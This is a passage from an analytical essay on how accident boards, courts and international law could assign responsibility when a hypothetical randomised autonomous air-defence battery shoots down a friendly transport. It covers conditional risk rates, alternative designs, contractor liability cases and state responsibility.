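Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 encounters involve a friendly aircraft that is descending towards the battery and whose IFF takes between five and fifteen seconds to answer. The battery shoots this aircraft down whenever it draws the short wait, so it errs in 30% of these encounters. In all other encounters, it errs once in 10,000.

| Situation | Encounters | Chance of a wrongful engagement | Expected wrongful engagements |
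|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft descending, IFF silent at first | 3 | 30% | 0.90 |
| Everything else | 997 | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| All encounters | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.00 |

The overall harm rate is the one the authority approved, but 90% of the harm comes from 0.3% of the encounters. The harm rate in the dangerous situation is 3,000 times the rate elsewhere, and a crew that made two approaches in that situation would have a 51% chance of being shot down. The short wait on the fatal evening can fairly be called unlucky, but chance did not determine whether the battery could use a short wait in that situation.

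If a friendly transponder had failed completely, the conditional rate would be close to 100%, because the battery would fire after either wait unless an operator stopped it. Changing the odds of a short wait would not help that crew. The hazard analysis, a list made before approval of the situations in which the weapon could cause harm, should include this case too.

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood (2024) argues that no single score can describe how reliable a weapon is. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine will get better results from it than a novice. Wood uses the term "predictable misbehavior" for cases where a weapon follows its rules exactly and still hits the wrong thing. Anti-radiation missiles, for example, generally home in on the strongest radio source within their view and can't tell a civilian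 transmitter from a military one. Wood blames the user who fires such a missile where both are present.

The battery's specification could likewise be sound at a base where aircraft approach on a shallow slope but flawed at this one, where they approach steeply. A finding should therefore name the place and the situation. Otherwise, commanders may withdraw the weapon where it is safe, or leave it unchanged at another base with steep approaches.

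### Whether anyone could have foreseen the danger

The 2016 paper *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes AI researchers who say that giving a system the wrong objective is one cause of machine learning accidents. But a bad outcome doesn't prove that a specification was wrong. Investigators first need to know whether the people who wrote and approved it could have foreseen the situation.

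The Tornado inquiry turned up evidence that planners had considered friendly aircraft that could not answer an IFF challenge. According to the Ministry of Defence, procedures for aircraft with a failed IFF existed before the shootdown. They didn't help the Tornado's crew, who could have used them only if they knew their IFF had failed. Investigators of the battery could look for similar evidence, such as maintenance reports of slow transponders, approach charts with a steep descent, and complaints from transport crews.

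Civil aviation regulators pay special attention to *latent failures*, faults that nobody notices until something else goes wrong. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted new safety assessment requirements for large aircraft, partly to reduce the risk of catastrophe from such faults, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024). The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), uses the term "catastrophic single latent failure plus one" for a case in which one latent failure and one further failure are enough to cause a catastrophe. A transport with a slow transponder is similar. Its crew may not know about the fault, and a short wait is enough to get the transport destroyed, although the wait is not itself a failure.

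Aviation engineers also use the term *specific risk* for the risk on a particular flight, given what is already wrong with the aircraft, rather than the average risk over all flights. This is a conditional rate. The FAA (2006) noted that earlier working groups had addressed specific risk analysis but made varying recommendations on the safety of critical systems.

Investigators should also ask whether anyone tested the situation. A random sample of 100 encounters from ordinary traffic would have had a 74% chance of including none of the dangerous kind, so testers would have needed to stage one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the requirement in Directive 3000.09 that training and doctrine help operators and commanders understand a weapon's limitations "in realistic operational conditions". If nobody had flown a transport's usual approach against the battery,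 it would be hard to argue that they understood its limitations at this base.

### What the approving authority saw

An official who was told only that the battery errs once in 1,000 encounters has not knowingly accepted a 30% risk to a transport crew. Investigators should therefore obtain the documents the authority had when it approved the behaviour and check whether they broke the error rate down by situation.

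Even the overall figure can mislead people who rarely work with small probabilities. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) imagines policymakers hearing that a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide, which they might reasonably consider fairly safe. The Defense Science Board had put the possible interactions between Patriot and friendly forces in the millions, so that rate could mean hundreds of fratricides in a major campaign. The authority needs the expected number of encounters as well as the rate.

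The figure may also have changed before it reached the authority. Scharre recalls that after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. The loss of Columbia fewer than 100 missions later suggests that the engineers were closer. Investigators should ask the battery's engineers what they believed the risk was and compare their answers with the briefing.

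Recent US policy on counter-drone weapons could make this more difficult. On 28 September 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up their approval, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo forbids the services to review a system's safety twice for one use case unless a "material change" brings a new danger. Approvers must also use another service's existing test results to approve systems for commanders facing the same threat, and must issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November, apparently of the same memo, so some details may have changed.

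The memo is reasonable because a base without a working defence is also at risk, and Hegseth told commanders to weigh the danger of delay. But suppose the services applied similar rules to the battery, and it won approval at a base with shallow approaches. Moving it to a base with steep approaches would leave the system, and perhaps the "use case", unchanged. No one would review the move until someone recognised the difference in local traffic as a material change, and a person who had seen only the average would have little reason to do so.

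If the authority saw the 30% figure and accepted it, the board has to examine why. The authority may have expected an attack that only short waits could stop. Its decision could still be wrong, but accepting a known risk is a different mistake from approving one that nobody had calculated, and would need a different remedy.

### Whether a safer alternative was feasible

American product liability law has a well-developed test for faults that every copy of a product shares. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which courts may choose to adopt, is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2(b), quoted in FindLaw's *The 3rd Restatement of Torts*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and not using that alternative makes the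 product "not reasonably safe". Lawyers call this a *risk-utility test* because it weighs a design's danger against its usefulness.

A board can use the reasoning behind this test. It would need to describe a specific change, show that the change would have prevented much of the harm, and estimate how much it would have weakened protection against the enemy. The test doesn't settle who could sue over a weapon, since military contractors have special protections, discussed later.

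To exclude short waits in the dangerous situation, the designer needs a rule based on information the battery has when it makes the draw, such as whether the aircraft is in the corridor that transports use. The rule can't single out *friendly* aircraft that descend without answering, because the battery has not yet identified the aircraft as friendly or hostile. Suppose that all the dangerous encounters happen in the corridor, which accounts for 20 of every 1,000 encounters. The designer could lower the probability of a short wait there and leave it at 30% everywhere else.

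| Chance of a short wait in the corridor | Expected wrongful engagements per 1,000 encounters | Short waits overall |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.00 | 30.0% |
| 10% | 0.40 | 29.6% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 29.5% |
| 0% | 0.10 | 29.4% |

Excluding short waits in the corridor removes 90% of the expected harm and hardly changes how often the battery uses short waits overall. An enemy attacking from any other direction would face the same odds as before, but one who learned of the rule could fly down the corridor and count on a fifteen-second wait.

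The board can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that a short wait always stops an attacker in time, a long wait never does, and each successful attack does as much harm as losing one transport. Allowing short waits in the corridor leads to the loss of 0.9 transports per 1,000 encounters and stops 30% of the attacks made there. If attackers don't change their routes, excluding short waits is better as long as there are fewer than three such attacks per 1,000 encounters. If nobody had attacked through the corridor before, but excluding short waits drew attackers into it, 0.9 attacks per 1,000 encounters would cancel the benefit. A designer who feared this might prefer a 5% chance of a short wait there to none.

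Some alternatives leave the randomiser unchanged. After the Tornado's loss, the commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning work for every type of IFF failure. Measures like these could make friendly aircraft less likely to fly with a failed IFF, without revealing anything about the waits to an attacker.

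The board should judge an alternative by what was possible when the authority approved the weapon. According to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*, the Restatement does not require the alternative to have been on the market, as long as an expert can testify that the maker could reasonably have adopted it when the product was sold. A corridor rule would probably pass, since it needs only a map and a second probability. The Restatement also allows liability without any alternative when a product is so dangerous and so useless that no reasonable person who understood the risks would use it. The battery protects an airbase, so this exception would hardly apply.

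Not all American courts use this test. In some states, a product can be defective because it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, Clune (2024) defends this older standard, which he writes that about half of the states have abandoned or restricted in favour of risk-utility. The standard has some appeal here, because a base commander who had heard "one in 1,000" would be shocked to learn that the figure for some of his own transports was 30%. But Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, argue that expectations can work as a test on their own only when a product malfunctions. As the Restatement's principal drafters, they were defending their own work, but the distinction is useful. Everyone expects a randomiser not to jam, so investigators can call a jam a defect without comparing designs.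 But to decide whether a working battery should use short waits in the corridor, they have to consider what would happen without them.

### Acceptable options or an acceptable average

Suppose a human operator fires on a descending aircraft after five seconds, although he knows that friendly transports there often take longer than that to answer. He could hardly defend himself by saying that he rolled a die to decide how long to wait, and that he usually waits fifteen seconds. One could argue that a weapon should meet the same standard by randomising only among behaviours that would each be acceptable in the circumstances if someone chose them deliberately.

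It is unclear whether anyone has defended this rule for randomised weapons in print, so the case for it here is drawn from related arguments. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) sets out the nearest one in order to reject it. According to this argument, autonomous weapons would expose civilians to a lethal risk they had not agreed to and did not benefit from, while sparing the soldiers the weapons replaced. Only perfect reliability would be good enough, and someone would be to blame for every wrongful killing.

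The argument draws on the philosopher James Lenman's principle that people who impose a risk should aim their precautions at the safety of each person affected. Lenman imagines 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would halve everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another would almost eliminate the risk for 19 million people but raise it fivefold, to 1 in 100,000, for the other million. The second policy would leave only 11 expected deaths, but the million could object that they were put in more danger to make others safer. Transport crews could object in the same way if a designer answered them by pointing to the 997 safer encounters.

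A system can also easily meet a limit on its average error rate by making a reckless behaviour rare. If a battery fired without any IFF query in one encounter out of 1,000, and otherwise made no mistakes, it would cause at most one wrongful engagement per 1,000 encounters. Few people would approve that behaviour at any probability. The random draw is no defence for a harmful engagement, because it can't make an unacceptable option acceptable. If every option was acceptable, the engagement is excusable because the chosen option was acceptable, whether or not it was drawn at random.

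Simpson and Müller defend the opposite view, that some rate of wrongful killing can be permissible. They use *tolerance level* to mean the reliability a system must achieve, and set it by weighing the system's value, the cost of making it safer, and who would be harmed if it failed. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Their closest parallel to the battery is the malaria drug mefloquine. If the standard is that at most one patient in 1,000 hallucinates, one case doesn't show whether the drug meets it. The company may owe that patient compensation, but selling the drug can still be right.

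The same reasoning applies to conventional munitions, although Simpson and Müller don't use that example. Artillery shells scatter around the point they are aimed at, and some fail to explode and remain dangerous. Armies accept both within limits and don't treat every stray shell as proof of a defective gun.

Others also accept that some errors are permissible. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, sets the standard at the average performance of human-controlled weapons and argues that states would be obliged to deploy autonomous weapons that met it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control campaigns for limits on such weapons, but an essay it published, *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, concedes that the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets can't reasonably require perfect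 machines or forbid a commander to take some risk of a mistake. The dispute would then be about how much risk is acceptable.

The strongest reason for judging the average is that every option in air defence may kill someone. A long wait is safer for transports but more dangerous for people on the base. The short wait is also useful partly because it means attackers can't rely on the long one, a benefit that anyone judging each wait alone will miss.

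But this defence is limited. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and also that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. If the corridor rule was feasible and would have lowered the total risk, a battery without it fails the second requirement even at exactly one wrongful engagement per 1,000 encounters. Simpson and Müller were writing about civilians on the other side, whereas transport crews benefit from a battery that guards their own base. That benefit makes it easier to justify exposing the crews to some risk, but it hardly justifies a needless 30%.

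The munitions comparison has a similar limit. Gunners can't stop shells from scattering, but they know how far shells scatter and can aim further from a village to allow for it. If nearly all the patients who hallucinated on mefloquine shared an illness that doctors could detect, an average risk of one in 1,000 wouldn't justify giving the drug to people with that illness. In both cases, a responsible person bases the decision on the risk in the particular situation.

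The two views would still conflict when the short wait is dangerous and every alternative is worse overall. Someone who insists on acceptable options could say that the risk to the crews is too high whatever the benefit, while Simpson and Müller might permit it. A board doesn't need to resolve this if it finds that a feasible rule would have protected the transport, because the specification then fails under either view. In future, the authority could set one limit for the overall rate and another for each situation in the hazard analysis.

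### Choosing the situation after the shootdown

A manufacturer can object that any accident looks likely if investigators describe it narrowly enough. The battery errs in one of every 1,000 encounters overall, in 30% of encounters with descending transports that answer late, and in 100% of encounters where the transport answers after eight seconds and the battery has drawn the short wait. Investigators could find any specification flawed by adding details in this way.

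Investigators can avoid the most extreme version by using only facts the authority could have known before the draw. These include the slope of the approach and how often transports answer late, but not the length of the wait that evening. That still leaves many categories to choose from. Suppose a log has 4,000 encounters and four wrongful engagements, and investigators sort it into 200 groups of 20. Any group with a wrongful engagement will have a harm rate of at least 5%, fifty times the average, even if the errors fell at random. Choosing a period after seeing the harm creates the same selection effect.

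The best protection is to use the categories in the hazard analysis, because they were set before anyone knew which aircraft the battery would shoot down. This also keeps the manufacturer from combining descending transports with every airliner passing high overhead and reporting a reassuring average.

But the hazard analysis may have left out steep approaches, and the people who wrote it should not benefit from the omission. Investigators therefore need to be able to add a category, provided that they test it on data they didn't use to find it. They could do this without risking another aircraft by switching off the launchers and timing the IFF answers of the next 100 transports that approach steeply. If one in ten answers late, they should see about ten late answers. If only three in 1,000 do, the chance of seeing three or more is below 1%.

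Investigators could also simulate the approach using response times measured from real transponders. If they used the response times the designers had assumed, they would probably repeat the designers' mistake.

A new category that passes these tests shows that the specification is dangerous, and commanders should change it. To find that the authority should have known this when it approved the weapon, the board also needs evidence from before the approval, such as an approach chart or a maintenance report that someone could have read.

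## How the finding shifts responsibility

Accident boards that work to prevent further losses do not name culprits, but ministers, lawyers and prosecutors will use their findings to decide whom to question. After the loss of the transport, they would question different people depending on which of the four explanations the board accepted. A further fact, such as an ignored test report, could then lead them to someone else.

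### Whose decisions come into question

If the loss came from an approved random draw, the people to question are the officials who approved a 30% chance of a short wait and the commander who chose where and when to use the battery. Suppose the approval covered only bases where a descending friendly aircraft answers late in about 3 of every 1,000 encounters, and the commander moved the battery to a base where this happens in 30. The randomiser would still pick the short wait three times in ten, but the expected number of wrongful engagements would rise from one per 1,000 encounters to about nine, a risk nobody had approved. The commander would have to explain the move, unless staff had left the limit out of his instructions, in which case the staff would have to explain it.

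After a malfunction, investigators would turn to the manufacturer, the maintainers and the testers. A randomiser can jam because of a bad part or because a technician fitted a good part badly, so the repair records matter as much as the part. If a programmer swapped the two probabilities, investigators would also question the testers who accepted the software, since about 20 trial encounters would probably have exposed the swap. If the testers did find it and an official fielded the battery anyway to meet a deadline, the official's decision would matter more than the programmer's mistake.

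If an enemy supplied the false radar returns, the enemy at least partly caused the loss. Tricking a hostile battery is not unlawful, though arranging for it to kill civilians may be. Any air defence unit should expect such tricks, so investigators also need to question whoever judged the battery resistant to them. That judgement may have been reasonable if the technique was new. If intelligence officers had described the same transmitter a month earlier, investigators should find out who received the warning and why the battery was still drawing short waits.

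If the specification was flawed, investigators need to question the designers, the approvers and the people who wrote the requirements. A maintenance report about slow transponders could help distinguish their responsibility. The approvers couldn't have acted on the report if the designers withheld it, but they can't claim ignorance if they received it too. If transports began to approach steeply only after the approval, the officer who changed the route without asking for a new review may be more responsible than any of them.

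In all four cases, responsibility depends on who knew what, and when. A replay can't show this, so investigators need emails, minutes, test reports and briefing slides as well as the battery's log. Because the explanations can overlap, several of these people may be responsible for the same shootdown.

### Why a verdict of chance can suit everyone

The people involved will know what each finding would mean for them.

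| | Sanctioned draw | Malfunction | Deception | Flawed specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Has nothing to repair | Pays for repairs and may face lawsuits | Can offer to sell an upgrade | Can say it built what the government ordered |
| Approving authority | Can cite the accepted rate | Can blame the manufacturer | Can blame the enemy | Has to defend its approval |
| Commander | Can say he followed the rules | Can blame the equipment | Can blame the enemy | Can say he relied on the approval |
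| Testers and maintainers | Can say there was no fault to find | Have to explain what they missed | Can say nobody asked them to test for the trick | Can say they tested what the requirements listed |

A finding of malfunction or flawed specification gives some insider a strong reason to contest it, hire experts and demand the data. A finding of deception blames an outsider, but announcing it confirms to the enemy that the trick worked. A finding of chance gives insiders little reason to object, and nobody has to pay for a change. The crew's families may object, but they don't have the log they would need to challenge the finding.

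The international lawyer Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, quotes an account by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan of how everyone involved in an air strike can deny responsibility for civilian deaths. The person who estimated the casualties may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic figure on him, while the commander believes he acted on good information, and both can blame the intelligence. A random draw would be an even more convenient excuse, because no human made the draw.

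A fairer reason to welcome the verdict is that investigators may otherwise blame whoever was closest to the machine. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), Bo notes that studies of aviation accidents found pilots were still held responsible as control passed to automated systems. In 2018 a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Bo recalls that US accident investigators found failings by both Uber and the safety driver. Prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the criminal investigation of Uber. An operator who had five seconds to stop the battery could reasonably fear the same treatment, and a finding that the incident was an unlucky random draw might protect him.

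A finding of a sanctioned draw is less comfortable than a vague finding of "bad luck" because it means that somebody approved the short wait in advance. A board that reaches this finding should therefore name the office that approved the probability and state what risk figures that office had seen.

The person leading the inquiry should not have built, tested, approved or commanded the battery. Independence is of limited use without data, as the Canadian team found when it reviewed the loss of Flight PS752 without the missile unit's records. Access to data is not enough either, since the Black Hawk board had the lead pilot's account of four IFF attempts but reported only three. It would help to give the same evidence to somebody with reason to doubt the official answer, such as the families' experts or investigators from an ally that lost people.

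Those experts would need the random numbers, the software and the test reports as well as a summary. The government would have to secure rights to this material in the purchase contract, because a manufacturer facing a lawsuit may refuse to hand it over. Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy could exploit the battery's rules for classifying aircraft, but security-cleared experts could still rerun the decision and report whether they agreed with the board.

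### Suing the manufacturer

If the crew were American, their families probably could not sue the government, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States over negligence, does not cover injuries to service members in the course of military service. The manufacturer would be the obvious defendant, and its main protection would come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

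David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outwards against the pressure, and that other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the award.

The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a supplier of military equipment can escape liability under state law for a design defect if the government approved "reasonably precise specifications", the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers in using the equipment that it knew about and the government did not. The majority reasoned that contractors held liable for the government's design choices would either refuse the work or raise their prices, and either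 would affect the government.

The justices sent the case back without ruling for Sikorsky, because the appeals court might itself have weighed the evidence for the defence, which was the jury's job. A manufacturer relying on *Boyle* may therefore have to persuade a jury that its battery conformed to specification, using hashes, replays and counts of short waits. The families' lawyers could use the same log against the manufacturer.

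A sanctioned draw and a flawed specification have much the same effect under this test. In both cases the battery did what the government had approved, so the manufacturer has a defence if the specification was precise and the manufacturer had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A malfunction removes the defence because the battery did not conform to the specification. This is true of both the jam and the swapped probabilities, although the swap is a design defect. Whether deception removes the defence depends on the contract. It does if the battery accepted a kind of false return that the specification required it to reject.

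Even if every battery has the same fault, the court in a lawsuit has to know whether the fault was in the specification or in the code meant to implement it.

The wording of the contract could decide the case. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a government that orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not its design. State law could require a safety feature, because the maker could add it and still fulfil the contract. Suppose the Pentagon had asked only for a wait that "varies unpredictably", and the manufacturer had chosen 30% itself. The manufacturer could have excluded short waits in the transport corridor without breaking the contract, so its defence would be much weaker than if officials had examined and approved the figure. The defence would also be weaker if the Pentagon had ordered a standard battery by model number. The Court thought that a buyer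 who orders stock helicopters this way has shown no significant interest in which way the hatches open.

The duty to warn makes an ignored test result especially important. Suppose the manufacturer's own trials showed that some transponders took eight seconds to answer. If it hid the result from the government, it loses the defence even though the battery followed the specification. If it reported the result and officials approved the short wait anyway, it keeps the defence, and the officials have to explain their decision. But the duty covers only dangers the manufacturer knew about, so a manufacturer that never ran the trial would have nothing to disclose. The government can reduce this incentive to skip the trial by requiring it in the contract.

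Even if the families proved a malfunction, they would still have to show that the manufacturer's fault caused the deaths. Boyle's father had also claimed that Sikorsky had badly repaired part of the flight controls, but the appeals court rejected this claim because he had not shown that Sikorsky's work, rather than the Navy's, was responsible. With the battery, the recorded random number could settle the question of causation. If the manufacturer had loaded the wrong threshold, but the number was low enough to give a short wait at 0.30 as well, the families would have to challenge the approved short wait itself, and the manufacturer could use the *Boyle* defence against that claim.

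### Claims that arise in combat

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected claims over the Vincennes's shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, including those against the makers of the ship's Aegis system. A rule that protected manufacturers from liability for any harm in combat would go well beyond *Boyle*, because it would cover malfunctions as well as approved designs. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, described American law in roughly this way, listing manufacturers' wartime immunity separately from their protection when they follow government specifications.

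That broad protection now looks less secure after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor, set off a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted Nayeb, sued Fluor for failing to supervise him. Lower courts dismissed the case, holding that federal law bars such claims when they arise from combat activities under military command, even if the contractor disobeyed the military's instructions.

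The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three. The majority read *Boyle* as protecting a contractor only when the government had directed it to do what the lawsuit challenged, so a wartime setting was not enough. The federal interest in combat could at most block claims over actions that a court can fairly treat as the military's own actions or decisions.

*Hencely* concerned a contract for services, so it does not directly settle the position of weapons manufacturers. If lower courts apply the same reasoning to them, the makers of a battery that jammed in wartime could no longer rely on the war alone as a defense. The military approved the 30% but not the jam. *Hencely* therefore gives a manufacturer a stronger reason to want a finding that the draw was sanctioned, and the families a stronger reason to check that finding.

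The case also shows why it matters who investigates, because the Army was judging a series of decisions that included the military's own. Its inquiry found Fluor primarily responsible, but the military had screened Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban and approved him for employment. The Army's conclusion may well be right, since Fluor's staff had let him check out tools he didn't need and left him unsupervised for nearly an hour.

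### Whether the state has broken international law

The main international rules on targeting protect civilians, so they would not cover the loss of a friendly military transport. If the battery had instead shot down an airliner that was slow to answer, the state that owned the battery would be responsible for any breach of its obligations, even if no individual had committed a crime.

*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) distinguishes a mechanical malfunction from a design failure. The law usually treats a malfunction as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses it from responsibility. But if reviewers overlooked a design failure, the state could in some circumstances be responsible under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that requires its parties to review new weapons. A state therefore has a reason to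 prefer that investigators attribute an incident to a jammed randomiser rather than a flawed specification.

Force majeure requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, and a sanctioned draw is neither. A state that accepted an average rate of wrongful engagements would find it very hard to call one of them unforeseen. A state also can't rely on force majeure if it assumed the risk. A finding of chance may therefore leave the state worse off than a finding of malfunction.

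The state's better argument would be that it made an honest and reasonable mistake. Pacholska finds some support in court decisions and state practice for the view that such a mistake does not violate the rule against attacking civilians. But states must also take feasible precautions to verify a target. The victims' lawyers could argue that a fifteen-second wait was obviously feasible, since the battery used it 70% of the time. The state could reply that feasibility depends on military conditions, and that always waiting fifteen seconds would have exposed the base to attack. The court would then be judging the decision to approve the short wait, so proof that the randomiser worked would not help the state much.

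Pacholska also thinks it would be unfair to bring a commander before the military courts if a complex weapon had passed its legal review and malfunctioned in conditions like those of its tests. For future weapons that can change their own rules, she suggests treating the weapon as an agent of the state, so that the state would be responsible without a finding against the commander. The battery would not qualify, because it only chooses between two waits that humans have fixed.

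### When a mistake could be a crime

Bo was replying to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who had argued in 2023 that critics exaggerate the accountability gap. As she quotes him, a normally reliable missile will sometimes malfunction and kill civilians, and a soldier who had no reason to suspect this is not a criminal. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank is not a criminal either. Heller sees a problem only if autonomous weapons leave a larger gap than human soldiers do, and he expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets.

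Bo accepts that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. Calling a death a mistake can hide failures in how a military chose the target, trained its people or built its software. She also doubts that Heller's comparison is possible, since militaries don't publish good statistics on human errors and an accuracy rate from one set of test data may not hold in a new situation. She cites the writer Arthur Holland Michel, who would not accept a military's assurance that its systems are right 99.9% of the time unless the military could explain the other 0.1%. The battery's approved rate is also 99.9%, and most of its errors involve descending aircraft that respond late.

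Investigators don't need to separate chance from defect to apply Heller's comparison of totals, because an unaccountable death counts the same either way, but they do need to for his example of the innocent soldier. That soldier didn't suspect a malfunction, whereas the officials who approved the battery knew that it would sometimes draw a short wait. The example therefore fits a hidden jam better than an approved random draw. Bo's criticism seems stronger on this point, although knowing about a risk does not by itself make someone a criminal.

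*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* proposes holding programmers criminally responsible for risks they could have foreseen and that fell within their duties. They could be responsible for spoofing if they should have expected the technique and could have protected the weapon against it. They generally would not be responsible for errors made by people who label training data, because programmers may have no way to foresee those errors.

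A programmer might argue that the random draw came between his work and the deaths. One theory of causation described in the chapter distinguishes an intervening event produced by chance from one that the accused helped to bring about. A programmer who wrote the randomiser did help to bring about the draw, so under this theory the draw would not break the chain of causation. An aircraft that wandered into range because of a freak storm would be a better example of chance.

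Causation is only part of a crime. Negligence is not enough for a war crime, and lawyers still dispute whether *recklessness*, meaning consciously taking a substantial risk, is enough at the International Criminal Court. An official who saw only the average of one wrongful engagement in 1,000 would be hard to convict, even if he should have asked for more detail. An official who knew that late-answering airliners faced a 30% risk, and approved the short wait without any military reason, would be easier to convict. Prosecutors therefore need to know what the official had read as well as whether the draw was genuine.

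### Tracing people, or paying without proof of fault

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), examines how investigators could trace a violation back to people. It points out that states disagree about what the laws of war require of those who develop and use such weapons. Many people are also involved in both, so each person's duties may be unclear. The researchers therefore want states to decide those duties in advance.

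Opaque software may make investigations harder, but digital logs and audits could make them easier. A deliberate random choice is fairly easy to investigate if the records show both the draw and who approved or changed its probabilities. Tracing responsibility this way depends heavily on telling chance from defect, because investigators have to know which decision went wrong before they can find the person who made it.

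Human Rights Watch is more pessimistic and wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. It argues that victims would struggle to prove a defect in complex software, and that civilian deaths alone would not show that a weapon had one. A manufacturer could say the same about deaths caused by a sanctioned draw. Good logs and an independent replay would make a defect easier to prove, but they would not remove the American military's immunities or supply the criminal intent that most war crimes require. The case for a ban therefore depends only partly on whether investigators can find the cause.

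The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states pay for harm from autonomous weapons without proof of fault. Victims could then claim compensation without the random number, the source code or a radar expert. The state would also have a financial reason to make the weapon safer, whatever caused each shootdown. For example, the corridor rule would cut expected payments by 90% if each loss cost about the same.

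States have not adopted this approach. In its 2016 form, the proposal covered serious violations of the laws of war. If an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation, a state could still argue that it owed nothing for a sanctioned draw. A scheme that covered all civilian deaths from such weapons would avoid this argument, but it would need a separate provision for friendly crews like the transport's.

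Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because nobody faces punishment. Such compensation also would not help engineers identify what to fix. But if the families received the same sum whatever the board found, the government would no longer save money by calling the shootdown bad luck.
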